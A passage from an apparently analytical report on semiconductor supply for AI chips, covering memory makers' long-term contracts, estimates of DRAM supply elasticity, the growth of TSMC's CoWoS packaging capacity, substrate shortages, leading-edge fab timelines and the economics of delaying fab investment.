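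They also had less money for everything else. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projects that large cloud companies' capital expenditure will rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it will be 47% in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If their 2025 spending is set at 100, memory would cost them 93 in 2026 and 202 in 2027, while spending on everything else would fall from 105 to 95.

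### Long contracts and prepayments

In 2026 the memory makers began signing contracts that last up to five years. Micron announced 16 of them in June, covering about a fifth of its DRAM volume and a third of its NAND through 2030. Under these take-or-pay contracts, customers must pay even if they no longer want the chips. The largest set a price ceiling at the spring 2026 market price and a price floor that would still give Micron a higher gross margin than it earned at the peak of any earlier boom.

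The contracts guarantee Micron at least $100 billion in revenue, according to S&P Global (2026). Customers are also providing about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, which they forfeit if they withdraw, according to Fortune (2026). Micron repays the deposits towards the end of the term.

SK Hynix has similar agreements with 14 customers for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. It considers its DRAM and HBM effectively sold out through 2029, counting the deals it is still negotiating. Samsung has signed ten large customers, is negotiating with ten more, and aims to have 60–70% of its 2030 capacity under contract.

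These commitments came too late to explain the first increases in investment. Micron raised its spending plan to more than $25 billion in March 2026, but at the end of May its contracts guaranteed it only a little over $5 billion. Polysilicon makers, by contrast, waited for contracts before they expanded. The memory contracts matter more for the next round of fabs, because they remove much of the risk that prices collapse before a new fab has paid for itself.

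Multi-year agreements also weaken the effect of any further price rise. TrendForce found in July that they were already limiting what suppliers could charge American cloud companies, according to DRAMeXchange's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). Micron expects about 40% of its revenue to come from contracts with fixed prices or with ceilings near the spring 2026 level. If the market price then rose tenfold, Micron's average price would rise at most 6.4-fold.

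### New fabs

| Maker | Site | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | M15X | full production by the end of 2026 |
| SK Hynix | Yongin, first fab | starts up in 2027 |
| Micron | Tongluo, existing fab | meaningful shipments in mid-2027 |
| Micron | Idaho, first fab | first wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron | Idaho, second fab | first wafers in late 2028 |
| Micron | New York, first fab | supply from 2030 |

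Micron is also building a second clean room at Tongluo and adding clean-room space in Hiroshima. It expects a plant in Singapore to increase its HBM packaging from the first half of 2027. Samsung is spending on new memory fabs too, but it expects supply to remain tight in 2028 because building fabs and installing the machines takes time.

High prices have brought these dates forward by months at most. Micron moved the first Idaho fab from the second half of 2027 to mid-2027 and brought Tongluo forward by about a quarter. A fab produces its first wafers well before it reaches full output, so the Idaho fab will add little supply before 2028. Micron expects supply to improve gradually from 2028, while SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030.

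### The one-year elasticity

Samsung's accounts show that its memory revenue in the first nine months of 2026 ran at 4.3 times the 2025 rate, while its average price was about 3.7 times the 2025 average, which implies 16% more volume. The table compares this with a baseline of 17% growth a year, close to what Micron had expected for the industry in 2025 before demand jumped. The second row keeps Samsung's price ratio but replaces its volume growth with Micron's June forecast for the industry's DRAM shipments in 2026, which was growth in the low to mid-20s of percent, taken here as 23%.

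| Comparison with the 2025 average | Output ratio | Baseline | Price ratio | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung memory, Jan–Sep 2026 | 1.16 | 1.15 | 3.7 | 0.01 |
| Industry DRAM, all of 2026 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 3.7 | 0.04 |
| Industry DRAM, Oct–Dec 2026 | 1.44 | 1.24 | 5 | 0.09 |
| Industry DRAM, all of 2026, no baseline growth | 1.23 | 1.00 | 3.7 | 0.16 |

The third row is the most speculative. It assumes that shipments were flat in the first half of 2026, then grew by 6% in the third quarter and 20% in the fourth, roughly in line with what the two Korean makers reported and forecast. It probably overstates the effect of prices, because SK Hynix must have started work on M15X well before the surge.

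It also depends on forecasts that some buyers doubt. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% over the next two to three quarters. Both predictions could be right if those sources mean supply to customers without long contracts, who would get less while cloud companies get more.

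A reasonable estimate of the one-year elasticity is 0.05, with a range from zero to 0.1. A tenfold price rise would increase DRAM output after a year by 12% at an elasticity of 0.05 and by 26% at 0.1. The largest source of uncertainty is the assumed baseline growth, because changing it by a few percentage points can double the estimate or reduce it to zero. Samsung's figures also include NAND, and its average price rises when it shifts to more expensive products, which makes its volume growth look smaller than it was.

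HBM output could respond more strongly to price than DRAM output as a whole, but AI companies already buy almost all HBM, so the extra wafers would have to come from ordinary DRAM. If the price of HBM alone rose tenfold and makers moved 10% of their wafers to it within a year, as in the example above, HBM output would rise by half, an elasticity of 0.18, provided they had enough stacking and testing capacity. If the price of ordinary DRAM also rose tenfold, makers would have no new reason to move wafers.

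## Joining chips together: TSMC's packaging lines since 2023

HBM has to sit right beside a processor to be useful, and TSMC's CoWoS lines put it there for nearly all high-end AI chips. In late 2024 and early 2025, these packaging lines were the main limit on AI chip output. By the end of 2026, TSMC will have expanded them about ninefold in three years, much faster than it expanded its leading-edge fabs.

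### How CoWoS works

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of assembly. TSMC starts with an interposer, a layer of silicon that carries wiring and copper-filled holes but, in its basic form, no transistors. Machines place finished logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on a wafer of interposers, on tiny solder dots called micro-bumps. Heat melts the solder to join the parts, and resin fills the gaps between the bumps. TSMC then thins the wafer from below until the copper shows, cuts it into modules, and mounts each module on a substrate. The substrate is a small, stiff circuit board whose wiring fans out to contacts large enough to solder to a server board.

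Each HBM stack has at least 1,024 data connections to the processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot place connections this close together.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B200, use CoWoS-L, a newer version that replaces the single large piece of silicon with small silicon bridges set in another material. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that TSMC charges about $17,000 to package a wafer this way, against $12,000 for the older CoWoS-S. CoWoS-L had low yields until a design change fixed the problem in late 2024.

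CoWoS, TSMC's process for joining chips together, became the first bottleneck when AI orders jumped in 2023. Nvidia and its rivals could outbid phone makers for logic wafers, but few products other than AI chips needed CoWoS, so there was little capacity to bid away from other customers and TSMC had to build new lines.

### Growth since 2023

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so all the figures below are outside estimates. Those for 2023 to 2025 come from Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*. The figure for 2026 and the target for 2028 come from *AI封裝需求爆棚！台積電CoWoS產能傳2028年翻倍 月產能衝26萬片* (高, 2026). In April 2026, TrendForce reported an estimate of 170,000 for 2027. By July, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gave a higher one.

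| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Multiple of previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | no figure |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 |
| 2026 (expected) | about 130,000 | 1.9 |
| 2027 (forecasts) | 170,000–200,000 | 1.3–1.5 |
| 2028 (reported aim) | 260,000 | 1.3–1.5 |

At the midpoint of each range, capacity roughly doubled every year from 2023 to 2026. The 2028 target implies growth of about 41% a year after that.

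Wafers per month measure packaging area, and packages are growing. The largest that TSMC now makes in volume cover 5.5 reticles. A reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 860 square millimetres. TSMC plans 14-reticle packages for 2028, each with about ten large processor dies and 20 HBM stacks. If it doubled its wafer capacity and switched all of it from 5.5-reticle to 14-reticle packages, it would ship about a fifth fewer packages. Each would hold far more silicon, so the wafer count is a better guide to computing power than to the number of packages.

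Forecasters expected much less growth. In May 2024 TSMC itself planned to expand capacity by over 60% a year, according to AnandTech's *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Every Year Through 2026* (2024). At exactly 60% a year from the end of 2023, capacity would reach only about 59,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Trade-press forecasts from the following months were also low, including Chen and Shen's *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025*, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024), SemiMedia's *TSMC’s CoWoS capacity to reach 75,000 wafers/month by end-2025* (2025) and a projection by the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES. TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS-L/ S Reportedly Fully Booked, OSAT Partners Step up* (2025) came closer.

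| Forecast made | Source | For | Forecast | Latest estimate or aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Chen and Shen | 2026 | 70,000–80,000 | 130,000 |
| December 2024 | TrendForce | end of 2026 | 90,000 | 130,000 |
| February 2025 | SemiMedia | end of 2025 | 75,000–80,000 | 65,000–80,000 |
| February 2025 | SemiMedia | 2028–2029 | 150,000 | 260,000 |
| June 2025 | DIGITIMES | end of 2026 | 88,000 | 130,000 |
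| December 2025 | TrendForce | end of 2026 | 120,000–130,000 | 130,000 |

Forecasts made about a year ahead were accurate, probably because TSMC had already ordered most of the machines, but those made 18 months or more ahead were 30–40% too low.

### Why packaging grew faster than wafer output

TSMC expects its 3 nm capacity to grow about 25% a year between 2022 and 2027 and its CoWoS capacity to grow more than 80% a year, according to *TSMC Sees 70% Annual Growth in 2nm Chip Capacity Through 2028*. At those rates, 3 nm capacity would roughly triple over the five years and CoWoS capacity would grow about nineteenfold.

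Packaging is easier to expand mainly because its wiring is coarse. The wires on an interposer are hundreds of nanometres wide, so TSMC can print them with older lithography machines instead of EUV scanners. The other packaging tools also come from more suppliers than leading-edge fab tools do. In July 2026, Chen reported lead times of at least seven to nine months, while equipment makers worried that they would have to undercut one another for TSMC's orders.

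Buildings for packaging are also quicker to find. TSMC bought a display-panel factory in southern Taiwan from Innolux around August 2024 and began moving packaging equipment into it in the last quarter of 2025, about 15 months later, whereas a new fab takes years to build. TSMC is also putting up new buildings, and DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026) reports that crews are working around the clock. Brown (2026), in *TSMC Symposium*, reports that five of the 18 plants TSMC had under construction or had recently started in May 2026 were for packaging.

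TSMC found some capacity without new buildings. It moved equipment between lines to increase CoWoS-S output, and it passed simpler products to outside contractors.

Packaging also started from a small base. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers spent $8.3 billion on CoWoS in 2025, while TSMC's revenue from 3 nm and 5 nm wafers was about $64 billion. Doubling packaging therefore takes far less money and equipment than doubling wafer output.

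Higher packaging prices played little part in the expansion. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* described plans for a rise of up to 20% only in October 2026. TSMC built the lines because customers wanted far more packaging than it could supply, and it already earned good margins. Dividing the growth in output by such a small price change would give a huge and meaningless elasticity.

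The forecasting errors are a better guide to how much a tenfold price rise could increase capacity. By the end of 2026 TSMC will have 1.4 to 2.2 times the capacity that it or outside forecasters expected two to two and a half years earlier. If a tenfold price rise raised capacity above its baseline by the same factor, the elasticity after about two years would be 0.16 to 0.34. The true value could be higher, since buyers offering ten times the price would push TSMC harder than buyers did in 2024. It could also be lower, since TSMC would now be expanding from a base nine times as large.

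The one-year response would be much smaller. Machines ordered on the first day would arrive in about eight months, and TSMC would then have to install and test them. Packaging starts about eight weeks before a finished chip ships, so few extra chips would ship within the year.

### How Epoch AI measured the bottlenecks

Epoch AI has since revised its estimates of how much of the world's supply Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used in 2025. The revised model dates each component's use more precisely. It estimates that the four companies used 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of advanced logic, which is close to the original estimates.

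Epoch AI estimates logic wafer production from TSMC's revenue. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned about $8 billion from 3 nm wafers. At $20,000 each, that is 400,000 wafers, and since TSMC has about 90% of world capacity, the world total is about 445,000. For CoWoS, Epoch AI draws a straight line between year-end capacity estimates. It measures HBM in dollars, dividing one memory maker's HBM revenue by its market share.

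On the demand side, Epoch AI starts from its estimates of chips sold and adds chips that the designers had made but not yet sold. These include 600,000 to 700,000 Nvidia H20s that American export controls kept from Chinese buyers in 2025. It then converts chips into components. For packaging, the formula is:

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

If 15 packages fit on a wafer and 95% of them work, a million chips need about 70,000 wafers. To allow for time lags, Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of the packaging to the quarter before the sale. It assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafers about ten weeks before the sale, compared with 16 weeks in the earlier version.

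Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation. According to its *FAQ*, each of the 10,000 runs uses random values for yields, prices, time lags and other inputs, drawn from plausible ranges. Epoch AI reports the median result and the range that contains the middle 90%.

Epoch AI's results are close to most outside estimates. It estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and the bank JP Morgan estimates 192,000. Their estimates for Google's chips in 2025 differ more, at 81,000 and 96,000 wafers, perhaps because JP Morgan's number includes other customers of Google's partner Broadcom. Epoch AI also compares its shares with estimates from the industry site SemiWiki, but this is a weaker check because Epoch AI's capacity figures come partly from SemiWiki.

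The simulation cannot correct errors that affect every run, such as a wrong figure for TSMC's capacity. If TSMC could package 75,000 to 80,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, as TrendForce reported, the four designers' share of packaging would fall from 87% to about 81%. Epoch AI also infers chip numbers from revenue and leaves out the stocks that Google's and Amazon's partners hold, which makes its estimate of demand too low. Other designers, such as Microsoft and Meta, use some of the remaining capacity, so not all of it is spare.

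### What outbidding other buyers could have achieved

If the four designers had bought every advanced wafer, they would have had about eight times as much logic, but packaging and memory would have limited the increase in their chip output to about 10%. That increase would have required only about 40,000 more advanced wafers, out of a world supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million.

The designers would have needed about 375,000 CoWoS wafers a month to use all those wafers for AI chips like the ones they made in 2025. TSMC reportedly aims to reach about 70% of that by the end of 2028.

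Epoch AI's quarterly estimates suggest that output could have risen even less in the tightest periods. The last column below shows how much it could have risen if the four designers had bought all the packaging and HBM available in each period.

| Period | Share of CoWoS used | Share of HBM used | Largest possible rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 98% | 64% | 2% |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | 99% | 85% | 1% |
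| Oct–Dec 2025 | 84% | 97% | 3% |
| All of 2025 | 87% | 90% | 11% |

The annual limit is higher because it assumes that designers could save spare HBM from early 2025 and package it later in the year, when TSMC had more capacity. Epoch AI trusts its annual estimates more than its quarterly ones, but the quarterly figures show the bottleneck moving from packaging to memory during 2025, as TSMC added lines and each new chip carried more HBM.

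By 2026, the supply of logic chips had also become a tighter limit. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of both leading-edge wafers and packaging in September.

### Substrates and glass cloth

In July 2026 Wei called TSMC's packaging capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). But in August Jun He, who runs TSMC's advanced packaging, said the company was "getting very close" to meeting demand (TrendForce, 2026, *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield*). Investors expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow from about 20% in June to 10% by the end of the year. Part of the narrowing may come from shortages elsewhere, since a chip designer who cannot get memory needs less packaging.

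He expects memory and substrates to be the next bottlenecks, with substrates in short supply for several years. The substrate under an AI chip has many layers of copper wiring separated by an insulating film called ABF. The Japanese company Ajinomoto developed the film and makes nearly all of it. The layers sit on a core of resin and cloth woven from fine glass fibres. Silicon expands very little when it heats up, so large packages need low-expansion glass to keep them from warping. Another Japanese firm, Nitto Boseki, makes most of that glass.

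Demand for these materials could grow faster than the number of chips. A 14-reticle package has about 2.5 times the area of a 5.5-reticle one. If its substrate grows in proportion, twice as many of the larger packages would need about five times the substrate area. Chip designers could easily afford to pay ten times as much for film and cloth, which are a small part of a chip's cost, but suppliers would still need time to build plants.

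New suppliers also need time to qualify. He said that buyers were turning to several suppliers at once, and that this made production harder to control because the suppliers' materials differ in strength and in how they respond to heat. TSMC now plans to publish its requirements six quarters before mass production so that suppliers can develop and test their materials in parallel.

Engineers are also looking for ways to avoid the scarce parts. Nvidia is reportedly developing a package that sits directly on the circuit board, without a substrate. A solid glass core could replace the glass cloth. But according to *台積電（TSMC）的護城河從製程精度轉為封裝面積* (黃, 2026), the first panel lines TSMC plans for 2028 will use glass only as a temporary support during production.

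### Contractors, Intel and panels

Packaging contractors are the nearest source of extra capacity. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) reports an estimate that they will add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, which would bring the industry's total close to 200,000. The Taiwanese firm ASE is the main beneficiary. Contractors began with the simpler work that TSMC passed on, but some have started doing the harder step of placing chips on interposers themselves.

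Intel's alternative, EMIB-T, connects processors and memory through small silicon bridges inside the substrate instead of a large interposer. 高 reports estimates that EMIB-T capacity will equal 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028, about a sixth of TSMC's target for 2028. EMIB-T suits Google's and Amazon's custom chips better than Nvidia's chips. 黃 estimates that customers need two to three years to test a rival's packaging and move production there.

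EMIB-T also had a lower yield than TSMC's 5.5-reticle packages in spring 2026. Its yield was reportedly about 90%, against more than 98% for TSMC's, according to Chang and Chao (2026), in *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*. If the memory in failed packages can't be reused, Intel's process produces about 8% fewer working chips than TSMC's from the same amount of HBM. EMIB-T still needs substrates, so it would not relieve a shortage of film or glass cloth.

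TSMC is also developing CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a square panel. Large rectangular packages fit badly on a wafer, and 黃 estimates that about 45% of a wafer's area ends up in packages, against more than 80% of a panel's. On those figures, a panel 310 millimetres on a side would hold about 2.4 times as many packages as a 300-millimetre wafer. TSMC plans pilot production for mid-2027, and TrendForce expects full mass production in 2028 or 2029.

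## TSMC's leading-edge factories

Wafer fabs take much longer to add than packaging lines. In September 2026 TSMC was working on nearly 20 plants at once, about four times as many as it used to manage, and still could not meet demand. Most of the fabs it starts now will not affect output until 2028 or later.

### From site to working chips

To build a factory, TSMC first needs building and environmental permits and a site with enough land, water and electricity. Crews then put up the shell, which must be stiff enough to keep vibrations from blurring patterns a few nanometres wide. Inside, they build the cleanroom and, on the floors below, install the pumps and pipes for ultrapure water, gases and chemicals.

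Specialists then install the machines, which the industry calls tools, and connect each one to power, gases, cooling and exhaust. Tools account for most of the cost of a leading-edge fab. Once they run, engineers qualify the line, which means adjusting the tools until test wafers match those from an existing fab. A 3 nm wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over three to four months, so engineers may have to wait months to see the full effect of a change. Customers also test chips from the new line before they accept it.

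Output keeps rising after production starts, because engineers go on finding and removing sources of defects. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random:

yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. The table compares a phone processor of 1 square centimetre with an AI die of 8 square centimetres, which is close to the largest a lithography machine can print.

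| Defects per cm² | Yield of phone processor | Yield of AI die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

Halving defects from 0.2 to 0.1 per square centimetre gives a tenth more working phone processors per wafer, but more than twice as many AI dies. In practice, designers salvage some defective dies by including spare cores and switching off faulty ones. Even so, a new fab adds less to the supply of AI chips than its wafer count suggests.

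### Fabs in Taiwan, Japan and Arizona

| Fab | Construction began | Volume production | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first 5 nm fab | January 2018 | spring 2020 | 2¼ years |
| Kumamoto, first fab (12–28 nm) | April 2022 | December 2024 | 2¾ years |
| Arizona, first fab (4 nm) | April 2021 | late 2024 | 3½ years |
| Kumamoto, second fab (3 nm) | 2025 | 2028 (planned) | about 3 years |
| Arizona, second fab (3 nm) | late 2022 | third quarter of 2027 (planned) | 4¾ years |

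Builders worked around the clock on Kumamoto's first fab and finished the building in 22 months. The fab makes older, simpler chips without EUV scanners, so that time somewhat overstates how fast Japan can build leading-edge fabs.

Most of the delay at TSMC's first Arizona fab came after the building was up. TSMC moved in the first tools in December 2022, about 20 months after construction began, but production took another two years to start. In July 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the site had too few workers with the skills to install the equipment, and he delayed the start of production from 2024 to 2025. TSMC brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan, which local unions opposed until the two sides reached an agreement in December. Production then began slightly ahead of the new date. C.C. Wei, Liu's successor, later blamed permits as well, and said that building in Arizona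 took at least twice as long as in Taiwan.

The second Arizona fab was slow partly because TSMC chose to wait. The company first planned to open it in 2026, then delayed it to 2027 or 2028 while demand and American subsidies were uncertain. Once orders grew, TSMC brought the start forward by about a year from 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*, which also reports that customers had already bought all of the Arizona site's output through 2027. In October 2026 crews were installing tools there, according to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026), which includes a transcript of TSMC's results call.

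TSMC can build fabs faster in Tainan, where it already has a cluster of 3 nm fabs. In October 2026 it announced another there, with production to start in the first half of 2028, as Liu reports in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, although Wei had said in January that a new fab takes two to three years. TSMC may have begun preparing the site or the building before the announcement.

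Even on this schedule, supply would respond slowly to a sudden rise in demand. Finished dies take another seven to ten months to reach a working data centre, so the first AI chips from the new Tainan fab would be in use between August 2028 and spring 2029. The fab would still be some way from full output then.

### The expansion of 2026

TSMC spent $41 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and began 2026 with a budget of $52–56 billion. In July it raised the budget to $60–64 billion, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC attributed the increase to higher demand and higher tool prices, so the money will buy less extra capacity than the 15% increase suggests. In October TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% but left the budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%,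 leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

These are record sums, but TSMC is spending about the same share of its revenue as before. If it meets its fourth-quarter forecast, capital expenditure will be 35% of its 2026 revenue of about $176 billion, compared with 34% in 2025. It could afford to spend more. From July to September its operations brought in about twice as much cash as it invested, and it ended the quarter with $126 billion in cash and securities. For 2027, 华尔街见闻 cites an average analyst forecast of $75 billion in capital expenditure, while Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion.

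TSMC's estimate of the equipment it needs rose much faster than its budget. Cliff Hou, a senior vice president and deputy co-chief operating officer, said at the trade fair SEMICON Taiwan on 2 September that the estimate had risen to 1.5 times its end-of-2025 level within a quarter and to 1.9 times by July (林, 2026, *AI需求增速30年未見！台積電設備需求半年暴增90％*). Newtalk's *台積電：AI需求成長迅猛是30年未見 全球20座廠同時推進* (2026) gives the same figures and specifies that they refer to equipment for 2026. *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로* (박, 2026) puts the first-quarter figure at 1.25 times but also gives the 1.9 figure.

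A 90% rise in the equipment forecast is consistent with a 15% rise in the budget, because TSMC won't pay for many of the tools it orders until later years and has nowhere to put them until more cleanrooms are ready. Suppliers may also be unable to deliver so many tools in time. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that Wei told reporters in June that equipment for advanced chips was in short supply, and that toolmakers blamed a lack of components. A month later TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said he foresaw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion plans, but those plans may already have taken account of what suppliers could deliver.

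TSMC doesn't publish its capacity for each process. The figures below are from *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026), which relays reports from Taiwan about plans TSMC shared with its suppliers.

| Wafers per month | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | Mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | 120,000–130,000 | 180,000 | 210,000 |
| 2 nm | no figure | 90,000 | 110,000 |

If these figures are right, TSMC is making about 44% more 3 nm wafers at the end of 2026 than a year earlier, before any of its newly planned 3 nm fabs has opened. It did this partly by converting 5 nm tools in Taiwan to 3 nm. *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that this conversion was still under way in October. TSMC also raised the productivity of existing lines and used its 7 nm and 5 nm fabs to support 3 nm production.

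Converting tools to 3 nm takes capacity from other products, so TSMC's total capacity grows by less than its 3 nm capacity. Some of the converted tools could otherwise have made AI chips too, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a process from the 5 nm family. TSMC's revenue from 5 nm was roughly flat between the second and third quarters of 2026, while revenue from 3 nm rose by more than 25%.

TSMC already uses most of these measures. If prices rose tenfold now, it might still get 5–10% more leading-edge wafers within a year by converting more tools and delaying maintenance. That range is a guess, and it corresponds to an elasticity of only 0.02 to 0.04.

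### Why 3 nm ran short

TSMC normally stops expanding a process once it reaches planned capacity and invests in the next one. TrendForce reported in April that the company was making an exception for 3 nm because of AI demand. TSMC planned new 3 nm fabs in Tainan, Arizona and Kumamoto, with the first due to start production in the first half of 2027.

The first version of TSMC's 3 nm process, which went on sale in 2023, had low yields and cost too much for the improvement it offered, according to Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. Phones and PCs were the main market. Then Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moved their main AI chips to 3 nm at around the same time, along with the processors and network chips that accompany them. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*, TSMC projects that demand for AI accelerator wafers of all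 kinds will grow 11-fold over that period, or 82% a year.

Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI products take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. This increase greatly reduces what AI companies can gain by outbidding phone makers. Buying all the remaining wafers would give them two-thirds more at a 60% share, but only about a sixth more at 86%. In 2026, moving a quarter of the phone industry's 3 nm wafers to AI would have been enough for about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, provided memory and packaging were also available.

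The same analysis attributes the shortage to a lack of cleanroom space and predicts that TSMC will fall short of demand for two years. In July an analyst estimated that demand for 3 nm and newer processes exceeded supply by 30–50% and asked Wei whether the gap was larger. Wei said only that it was very big.

### Is TSMC too cautious?

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, argues that TSMC's caution has held back the whole AI industry. TSMC's capital expenditure fell in both 2023 and 2024, while cloud companies greatly increased theirs after the release of ChatGPT. Fabs that TSMC might have started in those years would be producing chips today.

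Thompson considers this caution rational for TSMC. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are for buildings and machines, so it bears them even when the fab stands idle. But if TSMC builds too little, most of the lost sales are its customers'. Thompson thinks customers cannot solve this by asking TSMC to build more, and that only a credible rival, such as Intel or Samsung, would persuade TSMC to take more risk.

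Wei admits to being nervous, and said in January that careless spending on this scale would be "a big disaster" for TSMC. In July he said that he discounts customers' forecasts because, although each is honest, together they add up to too much. If three chip designers each expect to win half the market, for example, they will together order 50% more chips than the market needs. TSMC therefore also consults the cloud companies that buy from its customers, and it has sent its own teams to check construction and power supply at American data centres.

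Thompson's account fits the 2026 shortage well, although TSMC had less reason in 2023 to expect a shortage of 3 nm chips in particular. His claim that customers' requests would not sway TSMC has looked weaker since July, when the company raised its budget and Wei cited pressure from customers. But competition had also increased by then. Apple had reportedly reached a preliminary agreement with Intel, and Wei said in October that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others. It is hard to tell whether pressure from customers or competition mattered more.

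### The value of waiting

TSMC can have good reason to delay even a fab that it expects to be profitable. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion, which TSMC cannot recover once the fab is built. Before subtracting that cost, the fab will earn profits worth $50 billion if AI demand lasts and $5 billion if demand collapses. The two outcomes are equally likely, and in a year TSMC will know which one to expect.

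Building now is worth, on average,

0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 5 − 20 = $7.5 billion

If TSMC waits, it builds only if demand has lasted. Discounting by 10% for the year's delay, waiting is worth

0.5 × (50 − 20) ÷ 1.1 = $13.6 billion

TSMC does better by waiting, because it avoids a $15 billion loss if demand collapses and gives up only a year's return if demand lasts. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

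| Case | Build now ($ billion) | Wait a year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 7.5 | 13.6 |
| Customers guarantee at least $18 billion if demand collapses | 14.0 | 13.6 |
| TSMC raises wafer prices by 15% | 12.5 | 18.2 |
| The good outcome is worth ten times as much | 232.5 | 218.2 |
| Rivals take 30% of the good outcome while TSMC waits | 7.5 | 6.8 |

Customers could provide the guarantee as prepayments that they forfeit if they withdraw, or as take-or-pay contracts like those the memory makers signed. The guarantee would add $13 billion to what TSMC earns in the bad outcome. It would work only if customers limited it to a fab that TSMC starts now, since otherwise TSMC could wait and sign later. TSMC has plenty of cash, so it would want prepayments mainly as insurance.

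Nvidia could easily afford such insurance. By Epoch AI's figures, a $17,000 wafer yields enough logic dies for about 19 B200s, which together sell for about $660,000. A fab processing 30,000 wafers a month would make the dies for $13 billion of chips in under three weeks. But AI companies are most likely to break their contracts if AI demand collapses, which is when TSMC would need the money. Cash paid in advance avoids this problem.

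TSMC can also build a fab's shell first and order the tools once demand is clearer, roughly as it did with its second Arizona fab. A few spare shells would have cost much less than complete fabs and would have let TSMC expand faster in 2026. Because so many plants are now under construction, TSMC may be able to respond more quickly to a price rise in 2028 than it could to the last one.

### Do high prices reach TSMC's investment plans?

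DRAM makers have raised their prices four- to fivefold since mid-2025. The Next Web's *TSMC does not rule out price rises* cites reports that TSMC was considering a 15% increase for 3 nm wafers in the second half of 2026 and another 5–10% in 2027. Together, these would raise prices by 21–27%. Huang told the BBC that there would be no sudden "fourfold, fivefold" increases.

Wei says customers could not survive increases on that scale. His claim is more plausible for phone makers than for AI companies. A 3 nm wafer costs about $20,000 and holds roughly 600 phone processors, so quintupling the price would add more than $130 to the cost of each phone. The same increase would add about $3,600 to the cost of a B200's logic dies, or about a tenth of the chip's selling price. TSMC could in principle charge AI companies more than phone makers. But very high prices would encourage customers to move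 to Intel or Samsung, and Wei wants customers to trust TSMC as a partner.

TSMC's investment plans therefore respond mainly to the quantities that customers ask for. Its equipment forecast nearly doubled while its wafer prices hardly changed. If chip prices rose tenfold and TSMC still raised its own prices by only 15%, it would have little more reason to expand quickly than it does now, as the third row of the table shows. But its customers would lose far more profit on every chip they could not get, so they would have strong reasons to offer guarantees, pay for capacity at a rival or persuade TSMC to accept a higher price. Any of these could affect investment, but negotiations take time, as they did for polysilicon.

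### What could limit growth over five years

Suppose that without a price rise, TSMC's leading-edge capacity would grow by 25% a year, the rate the company has given for 3 nm. After five years it would be 3.1 times today's level. If new fabs take two years to start producing, a price rise today can only affect what TSMC adds in the third, fourth and fifth years. The table shows the effect of adding extra capacity in those years.

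| Capacity added in years 3–5, relative to baseline | Total capacity after five years, relative to baseline | Elasticity for a tenfold price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| 3 times | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| 7 times | 3.9 | 0.59 |

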